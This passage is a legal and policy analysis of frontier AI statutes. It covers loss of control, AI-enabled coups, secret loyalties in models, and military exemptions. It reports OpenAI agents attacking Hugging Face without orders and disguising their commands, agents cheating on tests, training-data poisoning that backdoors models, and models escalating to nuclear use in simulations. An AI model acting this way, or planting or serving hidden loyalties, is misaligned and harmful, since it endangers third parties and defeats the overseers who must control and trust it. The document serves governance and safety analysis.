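California lawmakers chose to include the injury condition. An analysis by the California Legislature lists an amendment to SB 53 that limited some kinds of critical safety incident to those that "actually result in harm". A press release on the California Senate website, from the office of the bill's author, had described reportable incidents as including "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control", without mentioning injury. Under that description, OpenAI would clearly have had to report the incident.

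There are sensible reasons for a harm condition. It is usually easy to tell whether somebody has been injured, but much harder to tell whether a model has "lost control" or merely ignored an instruction. Agents also misbehave often. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. Reports of agents cheating on tests could overwhelm a small state office.

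But the harm done in July was a poor measure of how badly OpenAI had lost control. One agent had a key that could have deleted running Hugging Face machines, but it chose not to delete them, citing "huge ethical risks". Early on July 12, many of the agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped at the same moment, and METR could not determine why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13, a week before OpenAI connected its agents to the attack. With the same access and a more destructive goal, the agents could have done far more damage before anyone at OpenAI knew.

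SB 53 can also require a large developer to plan for an event like this one without clearly requiring the developer to report it. The developer's framework has to address unsupervised cyberattacks and models that evade control, including during internal use, because the planning duty covers what could happen. Three of the four reporting triggers depend instead on what did happen.

A law could take an agent's conduct into account without requiring a report every time an agent misbehaves. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious in depth, ideally with independent researchers. The FRONTIER Act, a bill, would go further and require some reports even when there is no harm.

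According to the state's complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, and had publicly disclosed 27. If none of them injured anyone, SB 53's loss-of-control trigger did not require OpenAI to report any of them.

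## Developers or insiders using their own models to seize power

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without orders, but a model that follows orders perfectly could be just as dangerous if the orders come from somebody who wants to take over a country. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how this could happen in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, an institute that studies AI strategy. They worry most about heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies. The state laws exclude lawful federal activity, which complicates the first two cases. Company leaders, however, run the businesses that frontier statutes regulate, so one might expect the laws to deal with them.

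### How a takeover might work

A coup normally needs many helpers, any of whom can refuse. Soldiers have to follow the plotters, officials have to keep the government running, and everyone else has to go to work. In an interview for AXRP's *46* (2025), Davidson mentions military rulers in Ghana who handed back power because so much of society was unhappy with them. If AI systems could fight, govern and run factories, plotters would need far fewer people to cooperate.

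The AI systems would have to be loyal to the plotters, and a company could arrange this openly. In one of Forethought's examples, a developer trains an AI system to replace its senior engineers and follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits, but managers argue successfully that these would hurt productivity. The system will then follow unethical instructions as long as they are legal, which could include an instruction to plant a hidden loyalty in the next model.

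In *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, Kwon and colleagues say a model has such a secret loyalty when someone has intentionally caused it to advance a particular actor's interests and the people who operate, audit or use it don't know. The loyalty could spread from model to model. For example, a chief executive who had replaced his researchers with obedient AI systems could tell them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would build the one after it, and eventually the company would sell the descendants to governments and armies, without any other human needing to know about the loyalty.

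Plotters would also benefit from having the strongest AI to themselves. A developer is unlikely to release its best hacking or weapons-design capabilities to the public, and it may keep them from most of its staff too. Executives can demand unrestricted, unmonitored access by saying they need it to be productive.

A coup could happen in several ways. Military robots secretly loyal to a plotter could seize the capital, or the plotter could hack the army's robots. A company with enough factories could secretly build its own drones, even if no army had adopted AI. A politician could also use AI for propaganda and selective prosecutions, and remove the checks on his power one at a time. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, includes a scenario in which governments come to depend on advanced AI for critical operations and lose power without anyone intending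 it.

Davidson and his co-authors describe AI that beats the best human experts in fields such as strategy and weapons development. In April 2025 they wrote that such AI was far beyond existing systems, but that many researchers thought it plausible within five or ten years.

### What has happened so far

AI companies have gone furthest in automating their own research. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude writes more than 90% of the code the company adopts. By August 2026 Claude was leading 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. Automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of AI activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. People still set the overall direction and make the major decisions, such as whether to release a model. Pistillo and colleagues fear that a misaligned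 AI could exploit this arrangement. A person trying to seize power could also exploit it, because fewer colleagues would see that person's instructions to the AI.

People have already planted simple hidden behaviours in AI models. One kind, a backdoor, makes a model misbehave when its input contains a particular trigger. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, describe how a pseudonymous security researcher planted malicious text in public code repositories. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on that text, and users could then get past the model's safeguards. They also cite Anthropic research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. This suggests that backdooring a larger model does not take proportionally more malicious documents, though the experiments did not include models of frontier size.

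A sophisticated secret loyalty would be much harder to build, because the model would have to work for its patron in many situations without a trigger. Banerjee and Aarne judged that current models lacked the awareness and agency for this. That judgement looks weaker since the July break-in, when hundreds of agents coordinated an attack and some disguised their commands, although they did this for test scores rather than for a patron.

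*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for a 2026 machine-learning conference, reports that researchers can already train simple secret loyalties into open-weight models. Auditors who see only a model's answers can miss these loyalties. The paper also mentions a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This is weak evidence of a deliberate loyalty, because a model could pick up such a habit by accident. But detection is difficult. According to Pistillo and colleagues, standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish normal models from ones that researchers had trained to be misaligned.

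The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, recounts a press report that an intern sabotaged model training by changing code, though few details are known. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) says that leading developers have acknowledged they cannot yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as employees working with a foreign intelligence service. None of these cases involves an executive planting a loyalty in a model that the public uses.

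### Would anyone stop it?

In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, Banerjee argues that one plotter is unlikely to get into every AI company, so a government could have models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI check each other's work for signs of secret loyalty. Banerjee counts only about 25 high-priority people or groups that a model might plausibly serve in secret, and auditors could test a model for loyalty to each by name. A plotter would also probably have to tell an AI researcher in ordinary language what to do, which would leave a record.

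That last safeguard is weak against a chief executive, who may be able to turn off the logging. Banerjee also thinks one company will more likely than not pull far ahead, which would leave no comparable company to check its models. Forethought expects the number of leading developers to shrink because costs are rising and AI that improves itself could extend a small lead.

Another objection is that armies adopt technology cautiously. The reply is that fear of falling behind a rival could rush them, and that a plotter needs only part of an army. Davidson relies here on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers mostly want to be on the winning side. Plotters therefore try to make their victory look settled, for instance by capturing radio stations. Davidson told AXRP that it could be enough for 10% of the military's AI systems to be secretly loyal if the other 90% did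 nothing in a constitutional crisis. This is a good argument about human coups, but whether military AI stands by in a crisis depends on its designers, who could train it to defend the constitution.

The hardest obstacle to seizing power is institutional resistance. Davidson accepts that coups are very rare in robust democracies and that American soldiers would be very reluctant to join one, but he argues that a plotter with enough AI would no longer need soldiers or the rest of society. That may eventually be true, but as long as power stations, hospitals and armies depend on people, refusing to cooperate remains a largely effective way to resist. A complete takeover in the next few years therefore looks much less likely than somebody planting a hidden loyalty in a model to use later.

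### A bloodless takeover under SB 53

Suppose a large frontier developer supplies the models that a state's agencies use to pay benefits, draft regulations and schedule inspections. The contracts let the company's instructions override the agencies'. Over two years, the agencies dismiss most of the staff who did this work. The chief executive then orders the models to carry out only decisions he has approved. The officials can no longer run the state without the models, so they sign their authority over to a board he controls, without anyone being hurt or any benefits arriving late.

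The risk clearly comes from a frontier developer's deployment and use of a frontier model. It was also arguably foreseeable, since Forethought published its report five months before California enacted SB 53. But the scenario does not meet the law's harm requirement, because it involves no casualties or lost property. Treating control of a government as intangible property worth more than $1 billion would be a stretch, because the state still owns its systems, data and money.

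The case also falls outside the listed conduct. The models do not help with any weapon, and the company uses only the access that its contracts give it, so there is no obvious cyberattack. Forcing officials to sign might be extortion, which in California can include obtaining an official act through fear. But extortion counts only if the model commits it without meaningful human oversight, and here the chief executive oversees everything. The models also do not evade his control, because they follow his instructions.

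The company can therefore leave this danger out of every document that the act requires. Making the takeover violent or the loyalty secret changes some of the answers:

| Variation | More than 50 casualties or $1 billion in property? | Listed conduct? |
|---|---|---|
| Openly loyal models, nobody hurt | No | No |
| Secretly loyal models, nobody hurt | No | Arguably, because they evade their users' control |
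| Openly loyal drones kill 60 people on the chief executive's orders | Yes | Only if his orders were so general that he did not meaningfully supervise the killing |
| Secretly loyal army robots kill 60 people | Yes | Arguably, because they evade the army's control |

Only the last case has a good chance of meeting the whole definition. The third case has the strangest result, since a massacre by a company's drones could fall outside the law because a human was in charge. The oversight condition makes sense if the main worry is a machine acting alone, but it counts human control as a safeguard even when the person in control is the danger.

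### Whose control?

The second and fourth cases depend on the phrase "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". The act doesn't define "control", and no court has interpreted the phrase.

An army does not control the robots it uses if they secretly serve somebody else, even if it gives them orders. Evading the user's control is apparently enough, even if the developer's chief executive has perfect control.

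The argument is harder to make about developers. A company acts through its executives, so a court could treat a model that follows the chief executive's orders as under the company's control. But if the chief executive has a model trained to obey him over the board, the company's internal rules and its published framework, the company has arguably lost control of it. California's instruction to construe the act liberally helps this reading.

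A developer would reply that "evading" describes a model that escapes human control, not one that serves the wrong person. The legislature's findings somewhat support this reading, since they mention "loss of control" alongside hacking and biological attacks but do not mention abuse by executives. The argument about users still seems slightly better, because it fits the ordinary meaning of the words. If it is right, a large developer's framework has to address hidden loyalties that could lead to mass casualties.

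### An employee without permission, an executive with it

SB 53 does more to address a rogue employee. According to the text from AGORA, a large developer's framework must describe how the company secures unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". An engineer who secretly edits a model so that it favours him is an internal party making an unauthorised modification. The clause does not mention catastrophic risk, so it arguably applies whatever the engineer was planning. But the developer could answer that the act defines the whole framework as protocols for catastrophic risk.

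The engineer might also poison the training data so that the company's normal training run changes the weights as the engineer intends. Banerjee and Aarne consider this the main way to attack a model. Because the company authorised the training run but not the poisoned data, it is unclear from the clause whether this is an unauthorised modification of the weights.

If a company catches an insider tampering with a model's weights, it probably does not have to report the tampering, which counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury.

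The word "unauthorized" is hard to apply to an executive. A chief executive who orders a change to the weights has usually authorised it by giving the order, unless the company's own rules bind him. For example, if the framework requires two people to approve every change to the weights and he bypasses them, the change is unauthorised. The company has also broken its framework, and California can seek a penalty for that. The act requires "internal governance practices" to make sure the company follows its framework, but it does not require any that could stop the chief executive, so the company decides how much power he has over its models.

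### Who can report it

Somebody inside the company may have to raise the alarm, but SB 53's special whistleblower protection covers only a "covered employee", meaning one responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A safety researcher qualifies, but a data engineer who finds the poisoned files probably doesn't, and neither does an accountant who notices that the chief executive is using an enormous amount of computing power. Contractors aren't covered because they aren't employees.

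The act protects a covered employee who reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate, but not one who tells a journalist. She also needs reasonable cause to believe that her information shows either a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or a violation of the act's frontier-developer rules. Evidence of a plan for a bloodless takeover does not show either on its face. Her better argument would be that the hidden loyalty could lead to mass casualties, or that the company broke its framework by planting that loyalty.

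Within these limits, the protection is strong. If she sues over retaliation, she only has to show that her report contributed to it. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

Large developers must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. The company must share these reports with its officers and directors every quarter, but it may withhold a report from any officer or director accused in it of wrongdoing. This exception is the clearest sign in the act that its drafters considered misconduct by a company's leaders, but it doesn't stop another officer from passing the accusation on.

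The data engineer has some protection under an older California law, Labor Code section 1102.5, which SB 53 preserves. It covers employees in any job who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of law. But Forethought points out that planting a secret loyalty may not be illegal in itself. If she reports something dangerous but lawful, she may have no protection under either law.

All of this depends on the company having employees who could notice a plot to seize power. If AI systems do most of the research, few such employees may be left, and an AI system that raises the alarm is not an employee.

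### What the EU's code requires

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* comes closer to naming the problem. It requires a provider to consider "concentration of power", but the provider can decide that the risk isn't systemic for its own model.

A plot of this kind would fit the test quite well. It depends on very advanced capabilities, and a secret loyalty could spread to every business and agency that uses the model. The drafters also tell providers to consider whether harm would be hard to reverse and whether a few people could cause it. The test fits less well when a chief executive uses an unreleased model to plan his strategy, because nothing spreads along the value chain. If he wins over officials by deceiving them, the plot falls under harmful manipulation, which every signatory must assess.

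Some duties apply even if the provider decides that concentration of power is not a systemic risk. Its report to the AI Office must explain which principles the model should follow, how the model ranks different kinds of instructions and which requests it should refuse. The provider must also describe how it uses the model to develop and oversee other models. If a company had trained its model to put the chief executive's orders above the law, it would have to disclose this or mislead the AI Office. A secret loyalty would not appear in the report, because the people writing the report wouldn't know about it. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* similarly says that governance may be able to deal with open loyalties, but that secret ones need technical solutions.

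The drafters explicitly include senior management among possible insider threats. A signatory must set a security goal that covers insiders and take measures such as background checks, staff training and checking training data for signs of tampering, which deals with the poisoned files that SB 53 may miss. Most of these measures work better against a rogue engineer than against a chief executive, who may have founded the company and can overrule the security team. The security chapter is also about risks from unauthorised access, unauthorised release and theft, so an executive could again say that he had permission. But the definition of insider threats covers "hostile operations" by people who already have access.

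The governance rules may restrain him more. A company can satisfy them by having a board committee or another independent body oversee systemic risk, and by making sure that the executive who monitors that risk does not also run research or products. It may choose a different arrangement if that suits its structure. As an example of a healthy risk culture, the Code also includes protection from retaliation for "any person" who gives the authorities work-related information about systemic risks and reasonably believes it. This covers the data engineer, but it is only an indicator of good practice. The EU's whistleblower directive applies separately.

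### Isn't this already illegal?

The best reason to leave this conduct out of a frontier statute is that other laws already forbid most of it. US federal law punishes insurrection. It also punishes seditious conspiracy, which includes agreeing to overthrow the government by force, with up to 20 years in prison. Selling an army robots that secretly obey someone else would very likely be fraud. An engineer who tampers with a model may be committing a computer crime. Directors have legal duties to their company, and shareholders can sue them. Prosecutors don't have to wait until a plot succeeds, because attempts and conspiracies are often crimes too.

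But these laws are designed for plots that involve human accomplices and often force. Seditious conspiracy takes at least two people, and a chief executive whose only helpers are AI models has arguably not conspired with anyone. The takeover by contract involved no force. One person can commit insurrection, but a prosecutor would have to persuade a court that an ultimatum about software counted as insurrection.

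Laws against private armies have a similar weakness. The Illinois statute that the Supreme Court upheld in *Presser v. Illinois* (1886) forbade any unauthorised "body of men" to form a military company. That wording may not cover one person commanding drones, although federal law separately bans flying armed drones without permission.

Antitrust law could stop one company from controlling all the best AI if the company beat its rivals unfairly, but Banerjee concedes that it is a poor fit if the company simply built better models. Company law depends on directors or shareholders who are willing and able to act, and a founder with most of the votes can replace the directors.

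The larger problem is that a successful coup could leave the courts and prosecutors answering to the criminal, so punishment afterwards, which works for most crimes, might not work here. Early detection by outsiders therefore matters more than usual, but criminal law does not require a developer to look for hidden loyalties or tell anyone how it guards against them. Existing law deals well with a rogue engineer or open violence, but much less well with an executive who quietly prepares a takeover.

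### What the coup researchers propose

Forethought's authors want AI companies to take precautions that would also bind their own leaders:

- train models to follow the law, and to refuse to help anyone plant a secret loyalty or get around security;
- let independent auditors look for hidden loyalties, with access to the model's internals, its training data and the history of its code;
- divide model development among separate teams, and keep a digital fingerprint of the finished weights in several places so that later tampering shows;
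- require several people's permission, or at least logging, for any use of a model without safeguards;
- set models to alert independent people if someone asks for help with a coup.

They want governments to require these precautions, buy military AI from several suppliers and prevent any one person from commanding enough of it to stage a coup. They also want companies to share their strongest capabilities with more people, including auditors and legislators from all major parties. Wider sharing makes a coup harder but gives more people the chance to misuse dangerous tools, so they would not share military capabilities widely and would have several government bodies oversee them. Hacking capabilities would go first to the people who secure critical systems, especially in AI companies and the military, and then to more people.

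Banerjee and Aarne focus on security, proposing that US intelligence agencies test AI companies' defences, that private security firms try to poison frontier models, and that the government write voluntary standards. Such standards would do little about a dishonest chief executive, though they would help an honest company. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to tell the government, using common measures, how much of their research, review and decision-making they have handed to AI. These reports would at least show when few humans were left to notice a plot.

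Forethought argues that a leader who wants power would struggle to remove the safeguards first, because he can't change a government contract alone and other powerful people would resist losing their say. Many people might also seize power only if an easy opportunity came up, so it helps to prevent the opportunity. A commenter on the post *AI-enabled coups* warns that some measures against coups could make a takeover by AI itself more likely. Audits for hidden loyalties look like a good place to start because they could reduce both risks.

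A developer could put most of these rules into its SB 53 framework now. If it then broke them, California could probably seek a penalty, though the company might argue that rules about bloodless coups are not part of a framework for catastrophic risk. The maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation, which is unlikely to deter someone who expects to control the government.

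## Military and national-security use

A chief executive who wants to take over a country has to overcome its government, which already has soldiers, police and spies and also buys frontier AI. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. All four frontier statutes limit how far they apply to government use, but each still covers more than the word "carve-out" suggests.

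### What the states exclude

California and Illinois do not count risk from "lawful activity of the federal government" as catastrophic risk, and New York does the same, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The exclusion covers only risk from that activity. A developer that sells a model to the army still has to publish a framework, test whether the model can help with biological weapons and report incidents, because the same model could do harm elsewhere.

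The exclusion also mentions only the federal government, so it doesn't apply when a city police force or an allied army uses the model. A private defence contractor that runs a model for the air force is a harder case, since it could argue that its work is federal activity.

Suppose the army lawfully deploys drones steered by a frontier model, the model stops obeying its operators, and the drones kill 60 people. The developer could argue that the risk came from a lawful deployment. It is probably better to attribute the risk to the model's failure, since nobody in the government ordered the deaths and evading a user's control is on the list of conduct. If the drones instead do what a commander lawfully ordered, the exclusion applies. The definition would often not be met anyway, because a human was supervising.

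California's SB 53 also gives way to a federal contract, but only if the two strictly conflict and the frontier developer itself is a party to the contract. A contract might, for example, forbid the developer to reveal that a classified model exists. SB 53 requires a transparency report whenever a developer makes a new frontier model available to a third party, including an army. Because the developer may redact the report for national security, it could often comply with both the contract and the act, and there would be no strict conflict. If even a heavily redacted report would breach the contract, the developer does not have to publish one.

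The clause could also override a safety promise in a developer's framework. If the framework bars supplying the model to any customer without a certain safeguard, and a federal contract requires delivery without it, the contract takes precedence. The contract doesn't have to concern defence, and the developer doesn't have to tell California about the conflict.

But the clause covers only contracts directly between the government and the developer. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, got its version of Claude through partner companies' platforms, so a conflict with one of those companies' contracts would not fall under the clause. The main provisions of Illinois's act contain no such clause, and Wiley mentions none in New York's. A developer there would have to argue that federal law overrides the state's.

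### Who decides what is lawful

None of the three acts defines "lawful" or names anyone to decide what is lawful. In practice, the developer makes an initial judgment when it chooses which risks to assess. Government lawyers may already have made their own, sometimes in classified opinions that the developer can't read. A judge might consider the question years later, if somebody has the right to sue and the government can't keep the evidence secret.

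The exclusion covers only lawful activity, so it would not apply if a president ordered AI-controlled drones to attack peaceful protesters. The developer would then have to assess that risk if it was foreseeable and met the rest of the definition. To do so, the company would have to write in its own published framework that its government might use the product to break the law, which a company with federal contracts is unlikely to do.

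Deleting the federal exclusion would not bring some of the worst abuses under frontier AI laws. A massacre that an official supervises throughout usually falls outside the listed conduct, and mass surveillance doesn't meet the harm threshold.

People might also reasonably fear many activities that are lawful. Anthropic told the Pentagon that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. A statute that excludes all lawful activity therefore fails to cover any harmful activity that other laws do not prohibit.

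### Europe excludes systems, not models

Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act excludes AI *systems* placed on the market, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether by a ministry or a private contractor. The article also does not affect the member states' powers over national security.

The exclusion applies only to systems used or supplied "exclusively" for military, defence or national-security purposes. According to Recital 24, which explains the article, an army's image-analysis system comes within the Act if it later goes to the police or a disaster-relief agency, even temporarily, and whoever uses it for the new purpose should make sure that it complies. A system sold for both military and civilian purposes is within the Act from the start. An army can, however, use a civilian system for defence without bringing that use under the Act.

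The duties on the underlying general-purpose model mostly still apply. Article 2(3) mentions only systems, while the research exemptions in the same article mention "AI systems or AI models", so the omission of models looks deliberate. A provider that sells a frontier model to businesses and to a defence ministry therefore still has to assess the model's systemic risks. The definition of systemic risk does not exclude harm that begins with an army's use of the model, so the provider arguably has to consider that as well.

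The law is less clear about a model built only for a defence ministry. The exclusion, read literally, doesn't cover such a model. But given what the article says about national security, a court would probably hesitate to let the AI Office inspect a model that a member state had commissioned for its own defence.

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU were among the first to sign. The treaty imposes obligations on governments but does not cover national defence. Governments also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, on the understanding that those activities respect international law, including human rights, and democratic institutions. This is a better condition than "lawful", because a government can't satisfy it just by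 changing its own law. But it is only an understanding, and each government would be the first to judge its own compliance.

| Instrument | Leaves out | Still covers |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Risk from lawful federal activity; duties that strictly conflict with a direct federal contract | Risk from unlawful federal activity and from other governments, if it meets the rest of the definition |
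| New York and Illinois | Risk from lawful federal activity | The same |
| EU AI Act | Systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes | Systems with mixed uses; general-purpose models on the EU market |
| Council of Europe treaty | National defence; national-security activities, if a government so chooses | Other government uses of AI |

### Anthropic's two restrictions

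The statutes do not regulate most military use, so the limits on it have come partly from contracts. The best-documented example is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes in detail.

From March 2025, national-security agencies used a dedicated version of the model called Claude Gov. Anthropic's terms allowed the Pentagon to use it for foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. For a while the Pentagon accepted these terms. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

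That autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and he offered several times to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services, which extended the dispute to every company that wanted to sell AI to the military.

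Hegseth met Anthropic on February 24 and gave it until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage government systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile because they imply that Claude is both too dangerous to use and too important to do without.

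Amodei refused. More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, and he signed a formal designation on March 3. The next morning, Emil Michael, the official who wrote the memo justifying the designation, emailed Amodei about a draft contract and said, "I think we are very close here."

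The Pentagon had a serious argument. Michael testified that Anthropic's leaders had said in December that the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its restrictions. A commander would understandably not want to call a supplier in the middle of an operation. Thayer (2026), who filed a brief supporting the government, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier creates uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses of a critical system.

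Michael also wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. But the evidence in the California case showed that once Anthropic has delivered a model, it can't change the model, shut it down or read what the military types into it.

The California court called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. This was reassuring for the Pentagon, but it also meant that the contract could do little. Anthropic might never have found out if the Pentagon had broken the terms.

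### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two different statutes, so the company had to sue in two courts.

On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair hearing beforehand. She also found that Anthropic didn't fit the first statute, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national-security system. CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* reported that the ruling barred the government from enforcing the measures. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier.

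Four weeks later, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The statute behind that designation refers to "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a system and does not mention an adversary. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its decision. Restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude had stopped it from doing tasks for government users more than once. A dispute about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would work when needed. On free speech, Katsas found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views.

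The two courts disagreed partly because of the difference in wording, but they also saw similar facts very differently. Government lawyers in California relied on Claude's refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin noted that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. An unnamed Anthropic executive had raised a question with a contractor about the overseas operation, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection. Lin's account of these incidents is more detailed and convincing, though judges usually defer heavily to the military about what it can rely on in war.

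The appeals court's reasoning is awkward for the frontier statutes. Developers are expected to reduce catastrophic risks under SB 53, and a main way to do so is to train models to refuse certain requests. Katsas treated the restrictions trained into Claude as part of the evidence that it was a security risk. Read broadly, that reasoning could expose any developer whose model refuses requests to the same label, though a narrower reading is that the decision depended on the refusal to accept the contract term. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a trade association that backed Anthropic, objects that the decision leaves contractors uncertain.

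On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it, because the court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless the court agrees to rehear the case, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain despite Anthropic's victory in California.

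Even a complete win for Anthropic would not restore the two restrictions. A contract can prohibit something that no statute prohibits, but only while the customer needs that particular supplier. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised its concerns, and OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the break. In a memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in that deal as "safety theater", though as the head of a rival company he was not a neutral judge.

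The dispute also shows how hard it can be to judge beforehand whether a government activity is "lawful". One court found that the government's campaign against Anthropic was illegal, and another upheld a closely related part of it. Anthropic waited six months for the first ruling, and the second may still change. A developer deciding which government activities to leave out of its risk assessment would have to predict such rulings.

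### Rules that do bind the military

Armed forces have their own rules on AI. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't ban autonomous weapons, but senior officials must review most weapons that can select and attack targets on their own, before development and again before use. The deputy secretary can waive these reviews when there is an urgent military need. Congress has required the Pentagon to tell it about changes to the directive, but the defense secretary can still make them.

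Wider national-security policy has been less stable. In October 2024, the Biden administration issued a framework that forbade agencies from using AI for certain purposes, such as removing a human from critical steps in a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Three months later, President Trump ordered a review of policies made under Biden's executive order on AI, including this framework. Hegseth's January 2026 memo has a section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Whatever survived the review, presidents and secretaries can rewrite such rules much faster than a legislature can amend a statute.

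Safeguards on the use of AI in nuclear weapons are slightly firmer. In the defence authorisation act for 2025, Congress stated that AI should not compromise the principle that humans must act to carry out a president's nuclear decision. However, this is a statement of policy and carries no penalty.

The law of armed conflict is harder to change. Attackers must distinguish fighters from civilians. The law also forbids attacks likely to cause excessive civilian harm and requires commanders to take feasible precautions. These duties apply whatever weapon a commander uses, so an army can't escape them by handing a decision to a model. Countries that have joined the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions must also review the legality of new weapons. The United States hasn't joined, but it reviews its weapons under its own policy.

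None of these rules requires an AI company to study its model and report its findings. The law of armed conflict applies only during armed conflict, so limits on domestic surveillance come from constitutional and privacy law.

### Chatbots in a nuclear crisis

Researchers can partly test how a model would behave in a military crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play national leaders in simulated nuclear crises. The models played 21 games against each other, totaling 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and an action, which didn't have to match. The available actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Accidents also made the consequences of some actions worse than the model had chosen.

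At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games. Full strategic nuclear attacks were rare, but no model ever surrendered or accommodated its opponent, even when losing badly. Threats led to escalation more often than to compliance. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but became much more aggressive when it faced a deadline.

These results are alarming, but they are weak evidence of how often a real crisis would turn nuclear. There were only 21 games, all of them began in a crisis between nuclear powers, and no human players faced the same situations for comparison. The models may also have treated the exercise as a game to win. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released much stronger models, which might behave better or worse. In an earlier experiment, published in 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues used a different design and older models. All five models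 they tested also sometimes escalated in ways that were hard to predict, which makes it less likely that Payne's results come from one peculiar set-up.

Officials with a few minutes to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons might rely on a model's advice, and the change in GPT-5.2's behaviour under a deadline is most worrying in that case. This danger is more plausible than a government letting a chatbot make the decision, which none is known to do.

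The state laws arguably cover a model that helps a leader plan a nuclear strike, because they include expert-level assistance in the "creation or release" of a nuclear weapon. Lawmakers were probably thinking of terrorists, but the wording isn't limited to them, and this provision applies whether or not a human supervises the model. The federal exclusion removes the risk if the leader is an American president acting lawfully, but on this reading a Californian developer would still have to consider its model's advice to foreign leaders on nuclear strikes.

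### Are the carve-outs justified?

Supporters of the exclusions can argue that publishing what a military model can do, and where it fails, would help an enemy. State emergency offices don't usually have the staff or clearances to handle classified weapons research. Congressional committees, inspectors general and military lawyers already oversee the armed forces and know far more about weapons than a state attorney general does. The Constitution and treaties also limit what a state or the EU may regulate in this area.

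Democratic control is another good argument for letting the government set the limits, and the Anthropic dispute strengthens it. Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive. When the appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation, it weighed the company's possible financial losses against having judges manage how the military gets "vital AI technology during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Someone who trusts the ordinary checks on government could prefer its limits to Anthropic's, even if Anthropic's were sensible.

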